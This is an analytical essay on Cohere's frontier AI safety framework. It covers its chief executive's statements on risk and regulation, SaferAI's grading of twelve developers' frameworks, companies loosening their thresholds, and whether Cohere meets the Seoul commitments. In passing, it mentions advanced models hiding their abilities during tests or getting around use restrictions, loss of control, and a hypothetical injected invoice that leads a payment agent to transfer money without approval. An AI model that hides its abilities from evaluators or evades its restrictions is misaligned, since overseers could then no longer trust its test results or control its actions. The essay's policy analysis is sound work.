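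Gomez no longer agrees with him about how far the technology has come. In June 2026, the journalist Eric Newcomer asked whether AGI had already arrived, and Gomez replied, "In many respects, yes" (Newcomer, 2026, *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk*). He added that AI could basically exceed human ability at whatever problem people pointed it towards. This does not quite contradict his 2024 statement, which was about exceeding people at everything. He also told Newcomer that the hardest tenth of business tasks would take a decade or more of technical work. Even so, his claim weakens the case for calling dangerous abilities speculative. If AI can surpass people at any problem it is directed at, Cohere would need a reason to think that breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen is an exception.

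### From extinction to dependence

By June 2026, when the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Gomez was concerned about another large risk. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "centralized dependence on a single entity is a structural risk."

While attending the G7 summit, he had proposed three tests of independence in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez, 2026). A country should be able to adapt a model to its own needs and decide when to update it. No outside company should be able to reach the data or the systems. The customer should be able to move the system elsewhere and keep it running if an outside supplier shuts down. All three tests describe the kind of product Cohere sells.

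The Seoul signatories used "loss of control" to mean that people could no longer direct an AI system, while Gomez worried about a country losing control to its supplier. Both concerns are real, and reducing one can make the other harder to manage. Nolan reports that Cohere cannot reach or withdraw models running on customers' disconnected systems. This protects a hospital from a foreign government's order, but Cohere also could not switch the model off if it discovered a dangerous ability after delivery.

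Gomez acknowledged other risks too. French Tech Journal's *AI pioneer Aidan Gomez warns democracies are losing the AI race* reports that he spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, about the G7 lunch. He said the leaders there had agreed on the need to coordinate on AI's downsides, with child safety and cyber threats as the obvious candidates. He told Newcomer that he was also concerned about employment, because AI "looks so much more like us" than earlier, narrow machines did and might displace more workers. Frosst, by contrast, calls the technology "distinctly not human-like". Gomez remained hopeful about jobs but wanted governments to plan for losses, with retraining or perhaps guaranteed work.

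### The essay of 13 September 2026

On 13 September 2026, Cohere published an essay by Gomez called "Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?", subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel". The day before, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for AI companies and the American government to slow the pace of frontier development. Anthropic's plan included permanent outside evaluators inside the companies, and Amodei wanted looser competition rules so that companies could cooperate on safety.

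Gomez accepts that the stakes are high. He expects AI to transform medicine, power grids and national infrastructure within a generation, and says that many people underestimate how fast the change will come. He writes that he does not downplay the risks. Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries, where a failure could disrupt essential services or national security. He also warns that a model that can find weaknesses in its user's code can find them in other people's, and that cyber offence "is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". He says this gap should worry everyone.

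Gomez writes that "AI needs guardrails" and that this has never been in dispute. He disputes who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. He objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies setting safety standards for the whole world while deciding how fast the technology advances. In his view, they are using fear to win exemptions from competition law, and he calls the result a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves. He wants people to be free to choose on the basis of scientific evidence.

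Two historical cases support the charge. In 1975 the American securities regulator needed reliable bond ratings and gave official status to three rating agencies, without ever publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The agencies collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In Europe, carmakers lobbied in 1985 for an exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

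Gomez's comparison to the rating agencies is a good warning about conflicts of interest and closed markets. It is a weaker argument against outside evaluation, because the remedy would be open criteria and evaluators who do not depend on the companies they assess. Cohere's own release decisions also fall short of that standard, because no outside evaluator has to approve them.

### Toronto and ALL IN

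Gomez repeated the argument at a national investment summit in Toronto on 15 September. He said the risks of AI were real, but the public and governments should find the solutions, in consultation with industry. He said Amodei's request to loosen competition rules should raise red flags, and he praised President Trump for opposing calls for self-regulation. He also wanted countries to coordinate globally on the risks. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) connects the debate to a researcher who had left Anthropic the week before, warning that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all".

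Cohere's framework is itself an example of self-regulation. Gomez could fairly answer a charge of hypocrisy by saying that a voluntary document is all a company can offer until governments write the rules, and that Cohere has not asked anyone to impose its version on competitors. That answer would not make Cohere's rules any stricter.

A day later, Gomez challenged predictions of doom on a panel at the Canadian AI conference ALL IN and gave the panel's government members three things to do, according to *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026). At the same conference, Cohere announced its merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, which *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) describes as an attempt to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement came within four days of Gomez accusing the large American laboratories of forming a cartel.

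### How the words fit the framework

As in 2023, Gomez rejects predictions of doom, wants rules to follow evidence, and supports some kind of regulation. The word "evidenced" in his essay's subtitle repeats the framework's first principle. Frosst's view has also barely changed. He told BetaKit in 2026 that nobody can work at Cohere and "think the technology is magic".

Gomez's account of the risks has changed. In 2023 he complained that people were discussing the wrong dangers. By September 2026 he objected mainly to who was writing the rules. His claim that guardrails have never been in dispute is accurate in that he also supported regulation in 2023, but it omits the earlier dispute over whether the gravest risks deserved attention at all.

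Gomez's warning about hacking is hard to reconcile with the framework. Cohere's low likelihood rating for malware relies on employers' controls, but Gomez now describes a general trend in what attackers can do with AI, and controls inside a bank would not stop that trend. He also treats it as already under way. If he is right, large-scale cyber risk counts as an evidenced risk under Cohere's own definition. The company could then set a threshold for it without abandoning its first principle, though it has not announced one.

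His description of banks and defence ministries as high-stakes settings also complicates the argument from context. The framework mostly treats business use as a reason to expect less deliberate misuse, but the essay shows that business use also makes failures more harmful. An error in a payment network could affect millions of people, compared with the one person a consumer chatbot's error may mislead. Judging risk in context could therefore justify stricter limits for some of Cohere's customers than for the general public.

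Gomez also told Newcomer that Cohere was "not trying to compete at the very frontier", and described that competition as a losing race over who could spend the most. He said most businesses were still catching up with models from a year or two earlier. Trailing the leaders gives Cohere time to learn from the dangers they find. This helps only if Cohere tests its own models for the same dangers, which the framework does not commit it to do.

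### Self-interest on both sides

There are good reasons to suspect self-interest. Cohere's leaders say that the world should worry about security, privacy and dependence on American suppliers, which are the concerns Cohere's products are sold to address. Thresholds would add testing costs and might delay a launch. The framework also serves as sales material. Carahsoft, which sells technology to American public agencies, offers it to them as a Cohere white paper. Seventeen days after publishing the framework, Cohere released a blog post, "Secure AI that's good for business and won't slow you down", in its *Secure AI* series.

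The larger laboratories have interests too. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion article in an Italian newspaper, describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic would voluntarily accept permanent outside evaluators, then ask governments to require them of its competitors. A large company can spread the cost of such a rule over far more revenue than a small one can. The article also points out that Amodei does not explain how he reached his prediction that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions in damage within six to twelve months. This criticism is close to Cohere's complaint about immature methods, but its writer does not sell AI models.

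Two American opinion pieces make similar charges. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too costly for generic drugmakers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the arrangement resembles the one Gomez criticised between rating agencies and bond issuers. The magazine also claims that METR, whose comparison showed how far Cohere's framework differs from the rest, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Readers can check METR's findings about each framework's contents against the published documents.

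But Gomez's picture of a private cartel is incomplete. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as writing that the most effective way to slow development is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. A law passed by elected legislators is not a cartel, although large companies may have too much influence over its contents. The big laboratories also don't always act together. OpenAI and Google joined Cohere in signing a public letter supporting open-weight models in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic was the main exception, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

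People with no AI products to sell have also criticised the focus on existential risk. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the power of technology companies, argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that official and philanthropic interest in such risks ended up strengthening the industry's ties with government. It observes that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. So one can put present harms first without sharing Cohere's commercial interests. But the objection to voluntary, industry-led safety work applies to Cohere's framework as much as to Anthropic's.

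Scepticism and business interest probably both shaped the framework. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because Cohere was already selling to businesses when Gomez first dismissed the extinction debate. His scepticism helps to explain why Cohere left out thresholds. Its customers' needs help to explain which harms it included, since the framework gives priority to the risks "most salient to enterprises". Scepticism has since become a weaker explanation, at least for cyberattacks, because Gomez now warns that offence is outpacing defence. Commercial interest would explain a framework that stays the same while its chief executive's assessment changes, but so would a delay in revising it.

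## The case for setting thresholds on catastrophic risk

The main argument against Cohere's approach is that some harms are too severe to learn about by experience. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and the industry changed its practices. A pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, or an AI system that nobody could control, might leave no chance to apply the lesson. On this view, a developer has to set its limits before anyone has evidence of harm.

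### Why fix a limit in advance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why AI developers may not be able to rely on learning from accidents. Some harms could be irreversible or global. A model's abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before safeguards are ready. An advanced model might hide its abilities during tests or get around restrictions on its use. Competition also gives companies a reason to put speed before safety. Hidden abilities would be a problem for thresholds too, because a threshold only works if tests reveal what the model can do.

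Supporters of thresholds often agree with Cohere that the research is immature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Karnofsky (2024) writes that researchers would need to know which steps of weapons production an AI model could help with, for which weapons and which people, and how to keep those people from misusing or stealing the model. In December 2024, when he wrote, researchers had no dangerous systems to study, no incidents and no statistics for estimating how often incidents would occur. He warned that firm answers might come only once dangerous systems existed.

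Cohere treats this gap in the evidence as a reason to wait for better methods. Karnofsky thinks that could take decades, and wants companies to publish rough "if-then commitments" now and improve them as they learn, much as they do with their products. An if-then commitment states what a developer will do if a model has a certain ability, without requiring the developer to predict that any model ever will. Until a model comes close, the developer mainly has to run tests.

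A written limit also gives outsiders something to check. For example, Meta's list of outcomes it wants to prevent includes the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and an outside evaluator could test whether a model can do that. An outsider would find Cohere's no-regression rule much harder to apply because its key terms are undefined.

Setting thresholds before training a model also helps, because managers do not yet know which product a limit will delay. Once the model is finished, the company has spent the money and customers are waiting, so managers have a reason to read ambiguous test results generously. They can still change a published limit then, but others will be able to see the change. In California, large frontier developers also face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it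 is unclear what counts as a violation.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented for illustration. Harm A might be a small data leak caused by insecure code. Harm B might be an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's payment system, which has never happened.

| | Harm A | Harm B | Harm B, if it is rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 times a year | 1-in-1,000 chance each year | 1-in-100,000 chance each year |
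| Cost of each event | $10,000 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $50 million | $0.5 million |

With the first estimate for B, the two harms together have an expected cost of $60 million a year. A developer that counts only observed harms would work on A and leave out B, which accounts for five-sixths of the total. The market would not correct this omission, because most of the cost of B would fall on other people. A $50 billion loss is more than twice the US$20.5 billion valuation that Bloomberg reported for Cohere, so a company of that size could not pay for the damage even if a court ordered it to.

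The last column shows Cohere's reply. If the chance of B is 1 in 100,000, its expected cost drops to $0.5 million, a twentieth of A's. The two expected costs are equal when the chance is 1 in 5,000. Whether B deserves most of a developer's attention or almost none therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Cohere could add that what matters is its own contribution to that probability, which would be even smaller if an attacker could use another company's model instead.

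Waiting to see whether B happens would not settle how likely it is. The chance of ten years passing without B is 99% if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and 99.99% if its yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, so a decade without B would barely help anyone tell which is right. Someone relying only on B's absence would need about 15,000 years without it to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 5,000, and AI models would have to stay the same throughout.

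The absence of a catastrophe is therefore a poor reason to leave B out, because leaving it out treats an unknown probability as zero. But B should not necessarily come first. Researchers cannot observe how often B happens, but they can test whether a model has the abilities B would require, and they should raise or lower their estimate based on the results. The example supports testing more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

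Developers that set thresholds have not specified an acceptable probability of harm either. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both companies define severity, but neither says how high a chance of such harm would be acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

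### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of Cohere's framework with those of its peers. They wrote it at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and published it in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria to grade each of the twelve frameworks that METR compared. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total grade.

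Each grade was one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the matter, 25% if it partially addressed it, and 75% if it covered it well and in substantial detail. The graders marked down discretionary wording, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher initially graded risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another initially graded governance. Two more then reviewed every grade for consistency. The graders published a reason for each grade, with quotations from the framework where they had found any, so readers can check the grades.

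Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and Naver was just above Cohere with 10%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Cohere | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding risks and working out how they could lead to harm | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
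| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 12% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | Decisions, audit, oversight and staff culture | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Cohere came last in analysis and governance, and tied with Microsoft and Naver for last in identification. It did better in risk treatment, finishing ahead of xAI, Magic and Naver.

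### Where Cohere gained and lost points

Cohere received the highest grade of any company, 75%, for giving priority to severe and probable risks. The graders praised it for explaining clearly how it rates the likelihood and severity of each harm. But the same process led Cohere to four familiar harms and no catastrophic ones, so the grade reflects a clear procedure and is little evidence that the result is right. The criterion also accounts for only 0.6% of the overall score under SaferAI's weights.

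Cohere scored 50% each for publishing its evaluation results, telling the public which risks it considers, and looking for new risks after release. The last score tied with Meta's for the top grade, but it seems generous, because the graders based it on Cohere's continuous monitoring of its systems, which they acknowledged was mostly a search for security flaws. Cohere scored 25% each for giving its Chief Scientist authority over releases and for using outside testers.

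Cohere was the only company to score 0% for a policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. It was also the only one to score 0% on all five criteria for measuring a model's abilities. These criteria include how often a developer repeats its evaluations and whether its testers try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out what a model can do. Cohere's statement that it evaluates models "throughout the model development cycle" was too vague to earn any credit.

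The graders treated the no-regression rule as the closest thing Cohere has to a statement of how much risk it will accept. They gave it 10% because it leaves Cohere so much discretion. They also gave it 10% as a procedure for deciding on releases. xAI got the same grade on that criterion, and every other company scored at least 50%.

Cohere scored 10% for justifying why it leaves out some risks. The graders wanted it to cite the studies it criticises and to say what would change its mind. The second request is reasonable, but Cohere does cite a paper on biological risk. Cohere got a little credit for giving its reasons openly, whereas five companies scored 0% on this criterion.

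Cohere lost many of its governance points for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. It scored 0% for board oversight, internal audit, procedures for escalating incidents, and protection for employees who raise concerns. A company that considers engineered pandemics speculative could still want its engineers to be able to report safely that a model was leaking a bank's data.

### How much weight the grades can bear

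SaferAI favours thresholds. It took its grading criteria from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which proposes a risk management framework for advanced AI centred on thresholds. Three people worked on both the paper and the grading study. The graders also expected security measures and safeguards to be tied to thresholds, so a company that rejects thresholds loses points throughout, and Cohere's score partly reflects how far it disagrees with SaferAI.

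That does not explain why Cohere came last. Without risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that depends most on thresholds, Cohere averages about 9% on the other three and is still last, just behind Magic at 10%. According to METR, NVIDIA also has no capability thresholds, yet it scored 16% overall, twice Cohere's score. It earned high grades for regular safety drills and for building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work. Cohere could have scored much better without accepting the case for catastrophic thresholds.

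SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of one company it graded, G42, which came third with 24%. The order in the middle of the table is less certain than the order at the ends. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers much more than the published framework, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, so Cohere's security certificates and Usage Policy did not count. A company with good practices would score badly if its document was thin, and a company could score well without following what it wrote. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on evaluation results that it had promised. The graders also recorded whether a company had a process without judging whether it would work, so a developer could earn points for a threshold so high that no test result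 would ever reach it.

Even Anthropic scored only about a third of the available points. SaferAI says it set an aspirational standard, based on industries such as nuclear power and aviation that have had decades to develop their methods. A company that matched the best grade on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard is at least partly achievable. But the low scores support part of Cohere's complaint that methods are immature. A threshold covers only a risk that someone has already identified, such as biological weapons, and nine of the twelve companies, including most of those with thresholds, scored 0% for looking for previously unknown risks before release.

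Karnofsky expects early commitments to be vague and poorly justified. American nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they study a limited set of failures that damage a reactor's core, whereas AI could cause harm in many more ways. He suggests that critics focus more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they list the questions they still have to answer. Cohere does poorly by this standard too. It has not publicised any revision or listed any open questions.

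### Thresholds that developers have loosened

Cohere's defenders could also point out that companies with thresholds have not always kept them. The clearest example is Anthropic, despite its top score. In February 2026 it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did the same. Stelling and colleagues had graded the previous version, and they mention the change in a later edition of their study.

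That version was already flexible. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed equally dangerous abilities without matching protection, because Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the overall risk. If Anthropic lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. It had also relaxed its rules on theft by insiders a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that had to meet them.

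In SaferAI's scoring, a policy on halting development is worth 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had earned half of that. If losing the pause commitments reduced this to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would drop by less than two points. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a company would halt development when it mattered.

Other developers have loosened their frameworks too:

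- **Google DeepMind** had promised to watch for models that sped up AI research to, for example, twice its rate in 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", and began to allow itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.
- **xAI** changed "would" to "may" in several places between its draft and final frameworks and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, which it had released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack.
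- **OpenAI** dropped a programme for finding new categories of catastrophic risk.

These changes weaken the claim that a limit fixed in advance is hard to relax under commercial pressure. They do not all have the same explanation, since a company may learn that it put a threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its revision. Stelling and colleagues cite Karnofsky's public defence of it for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. That argument fits his 2024 advice to revise often. But if a company can revise a commitment at any time, the commitment offers little protection against the company's own incentives.

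A further problem with tying safeguards to competitors' behaviour is that when one developer lowers its standards, others can cite this to justify lowering theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Both arguments suggest that voluntary thresholds will be least reliable when competition is strongest, and that a rule covering every developer would be more reliable than a single company's promise.

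The loosening is a weaker objection to the argument that written limits help outsiders check a company's conduct. Stelling and colleagues could document these changes because the earlier versions contained specific promises to compare with the later ones. There is no sign that Cohere has loosened its framework, but version 1.0 sets no level of danger at which the company must stop, so Cohere could accept more risk without revising the document.

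## Does the framework meet the Seoul pledge?

Cohere's framework partly meets six of the eight Seoul commitments. It does not meet the other two, under which signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. Cohere's defenders could reply that the no-regression rule is itself a threshold, that the pledge lets companies change their approach, or that the pledge does not cover a company whose models are less advanced than the leading ones.

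### The text of the pledge

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024. The British government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated to add signatories on 7 February 2025, four days before Cohere published its framework. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy with the wording from September 2024, also titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

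The companies promised to follow eight voluntary commitments and to demonstrate this by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks". They did not define severe risks, but governments at the same summit indicated what the term meant to them. According to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons. Of the four harms Cohere rates in its framework, only malware comes close to a risk of this kind.

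The table sets each commitment beside the nearest passage in the framework.

| Commitment | What signatories promised | Closest passage from Cohere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, considering its abilities and its context | Cohere "conducts evaluations throughout the model development cycle" | Partly met |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close models come | The no-regression rule is "Cohere's bright line" | Unmet |
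| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Access to unreleased weights is "even more strenuously restricted" | Partly met |
| IV | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | Regressions are "investigated and mitigated before deployment" | Unmet |
| V | Keep investing in better risk assessment, thresholds and safeguards | "More work is needed to develop methods for assessing these types of threats" | Partly met |
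| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | The chief executive delegates "final authority" to the Chief Scientist | Partly met |
| VII | Tell the public how the company is carrying out commitments I to VI | "We record and make available information about our risk management practices" | Partly met |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Red teaming "may include independent external parties" | Partly met |

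### The six that Cohere partly meets

Under the first commitment, signatories agreed to consider a model's abilities together with the context in which they develop and deploy it, which is close to Cohere's second principle. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations, but only "as appropriate". Cohere tests its models during development and before launch, but it describes no test for help with weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, so its assessments leave out most of the risks the pledge was about.

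The third commitment depends on the second, because the safeguards are supposed to keep risks within thresholds. A strict reader could mark the third unmet for that reason alone. But Cohere deserves some credit for describing both of the safeguards that the signatories gave as examples, which are changing how a system behaves and securing unreleased model weights.

The fifth commitment is to get better at carrying out the first four. Cohere contributes to technical standards, works with the benchmarking group ML Commons, and pays people who find security flaws through a bug bounty programme. Signatories also promised to invest in defining thresholds. Cohere argues that the methods for assessing catastrophic risks need more work, but it doesn't promise to do any of it.

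Signatories promised to give their governance sufficient resources and to review it continuously. Cohere names the person who decides whether a product is ready, but it doesn't indicate how many people or how much money it assigns to safety, and it gives no schedule for reviewing its governance.

Cohere published its framework on time and says it provides information to customers, government agencies and the public. But the document never mentions the Seoul commitments, so readers have to work out which ones it covers. Under the seventh commitment, companies should also share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. Cohere describes submitting its public models to tests by AI safety institutes, which is a different and more limited form of cooperation.

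The eighth commitment is the easiest to satisfy, because the words "if at all" allow a company to say that no outsider is involved. Cohere identifies outside testers and thanks two organisations for reviewing the framework. The company does not say whether any outsider checks that it follows the framework. One sentence on that point, even one saying that nobody does, would have met the commitment.

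### What the threshold commitment asks for

In the second commitment, signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risk, assess whether a model had crossed them, and monitor how close it was to doing so. They agreed to seek input from trusted actors and to respect relevant international agreements. They also promised to explain how they chose each threshold and to give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable.

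Cohere's harm table comes closest to providing such examples. It lists the severity of child sexual abuse material as "Very High" and that of malware as "High to Very High". But these ratings don't specify when either risk would become intolerable. Cohere doesn't set a limit based on rate of failure, level of ability or kind of deployment, or explain how it would choose one.

The promise to seek outside input raises an unusual problem for Cohere. The signatories listed home governments among the trusted actors and defined a company's home government by the location of its headquarters. Cohere's is Canada, which has agreed to invest in the company. If the merger with Aleph Alpha closes, Cohere will also have a headquarters in Berlin, and Germany plans to take a stake. Both governments could then advise on limits that might delay products from a company they partly own. Ownership might also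 give them more influence over its safety policy, but they would have a financial reason to use it sparingly.

### Can the "bright line" count as a threshold?

The best argument for Cohere is a note at the end of the pledge that lets companies define thresholds using capabilities or estimates of risk, but also "implemented safeguards, deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors". Companies therefore do not have to copy the capability thresholds of OpenAI or Anthropic. Cohere's rule separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones and requires staff to fix a significant regression before launch.

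Relative measures are also common among other developers. OpenAI judges uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Cohere's defenders could argue that if a threshold can depend on a comparison with other tools, it can also depend on a comparison with Cohere's own earlier models.

Signatories promised to identify the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, but Cohere's rule identifies when a model has become noticeably worse than an earlier one. A regression can be trivial, such as a small increase in unnecessary refusals. A severe risk can also be present without any regression, if the earlier model posed it too or if Cohere's tests do not cover it. OpenAI's comparison avoids part of this problem because its 2021 baseline stays fixed, while Cohere's can move with each launch.

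The same note in the pledge states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Outsiders cannot do this with Cohere's rule because Cohere does not define a "significant" regression. The second commitment also requires monitoring how close a model is to the threshold, which no one can do when Cohere has not published where the threshold lies.

The bright line is therefore a useful release criterion, but it isn't the threshold that Cohere promised. Even if it counted as a threshold, Cohere would have only partly met the second commitment, because it does not provide the explanation or the examples of intolerable situations.

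Cohere could have met the commitment while still judging risk in context, because the pledge allows thresholds that depend on the deployment. For instance, Cohere could refuse to supply an AI agent for a bank's payment system if, in tests, instructions hidden in an invoice made the agent transfer money without approval more than once in 10,000 attempts. This hypothetical limit concerns a known type of attack and includes a number that an outsider could check. Whether it covered a severe risk would depend on how much damage the agent could do.

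### What happens when a risk is too high

Under the fourth commitment, companies promised to set out explicit processes for handling a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. They would continue developing and deploying it only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Cohere's process for regressions is to investigate and mitigate them before launch. Cohere doesn't say what happens if the mitigation fails, but the bright line implies that the model would not be ready. The Chief Scientist could presumably also refuse to release a model for other reasons. A sympathetic reader might see this as an unwritten commitment to hold back a dangerous product.

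The signatories promised an explicit process, but Cohere's process begins only when a model performs worse than its predecessor, and it applies only to launches. A model with a dangerous new ability is a risk before any customer gets access, because someone could steal the weights or the model could cause harm during internal use. The fourth commitment covers development for this reason, but Cohere describes no circumstances in which it would stop training a model.

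If the bright line counted as a threshold, Cohere would partly meet this commitment too, since it would have a process for delaying deployment. It would still lack the promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. This is the most demanding of the eight promises, but a company that considers catastrophic risks speculative might expect never to have to keep it, which would make it easier to put in writing.

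### Does the pledge let companies change their approach?

Cohere has another possible defence in the opening paragraphs of the pledge. Because the science was still developing, the signatories allowed their approaches to the three broad outcomes to "evolve in the future", provided they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. The first outcome is to identify, assess and manage risks effectively, and none of the three mentions thresholds, which appear only in the numbered commitments and the closing note.

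On this reading, thresholds are one way to manage risk, and a company may replace them if it explains why. In its framework, Cohere explained why it considered the research on catastrophic risk too immature to guide its decisions, which is more open than ignoring the matter.

The defence has two weaknesses. Cohere did not present its decision as a change from the Seoul commitments, although the signatories promised to be transparent about such changes. Its reasons also apply only to thresholds for speculative risks, and do not explain why it sets no threshold for severe risks it considers measurable, such as a cyberattack made possible by malware or insecure code. If the clause let companies drop any commitment by giving a reason, the pledge would require very little of them.

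### Is Cohere a frontier developer?

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They also said that all references to AI models in the commitments meant only frontier models. Read literally, this wording could exempt Cohere from nearly everything in the table.

The facts support the literal argument. Gomez has said that Cohere is not trying to compete at the very frontier. If none of the company's models matches the best, it has no frontier model whose risks it must assess or whose release it must halt.

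This argument has several problems. Few of the sixteen original signatories had a model that matched the best available in May 2024. They included IBM, Samsung and Naver, and governments are unlikely to have collected signatures from companies the pledge did not apply to. Under the strictest reading, a company would also lose its obligations whenever a rival released a better model, even though its own model was no less dangerous.

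The definition also doesn't specify a date for the comparison. If "the most advanced models" means those that existed when the companies signed, a model from 2026 could qualify while trailing the current leaders by a wide margin. If it means the most advanced models at any given time, the set of frontier models changes as better ones are released. The signatories did not choose between these readings. The second is the more natural reading of the words, but the first fits the purpose of the pledge better, since what a model can help someone do depends on its abilities, not its rank.

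Cohere's conduct also counts against the exemption. It put "frontier model" in the framework's title, describes its models as "cutting-edge", and presented the framework as part of its industry commitments. It has not publicly argued that its models fall outside the definition. If Cohere wanted to rely on the exemption, it could have said that its current models were below the frontier and set out what it would do if a later model reached it.

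That would also resolve much of the dispute. Each organisation promised to publish a framework by a deadline, whatever its models could do at the time. A company can set thresholds years before it has a model that might cross them. A developer behind the frontier may therefore have fewer tests to run and no release to halt, but it still has to tell the public what its thresholds are. Cohere's distance from the leading developers justifies light testing more than it justifies leaving thresholds out of its framework.

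### Why METR lists Cohere as having published

METR includes Cohere on its list of companies that have published frontier safety policies. The list shows only whether a company has published a policy, and METR warns that including documents is not "an endorsement of their substance". The total also depends on the date. An earlier version of the list had eleven policies and placed NVIDIA among the signatories that had published nothing, while METR's December 2025 comparison covered twelve.

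METR applies a minimal test of content. It left out IBM because the company had summarised its existing governance "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". Including Cohere was a close call, because its document also consists largely of existing practices and sets no limits on severe risk. But Cohere did publish a dedicated framework and discuss why it treats catastrophic risks differently.

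Other assessments measure different things, so Cohere can appear on a list of companies that published a framework and still come last in a ranking. METR's comparison counts the topics each company covers, while SaferAI graded how well companies manage risk, using a standard more demanding than the pledge. None of these results shows whether Cohere kept each promise it made in Seoul.

### The practices carried over from the White House

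Alongside the eight numbered commitments, the Seoul signatories affirmed a list of current best practices. The list closely follows the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in 2023, which Cohere joined that September. Cohere does better here, because much of the list concerns security and openness:

- **Protecting model weights and finding flaws:** Cohere restricts access to unreleased weights, guards against insider threats, and rewards outsiders who report vulnerabilities. This is its strongest area.
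- **Sharing information and reporting publicly:** Cohere works with several industry security groups and publishes its models' capabilities, limitations and evaluation results.
- **Research on societal risks:** Its research lab studies AI risks among other subjects and supports outside researchers with grants.
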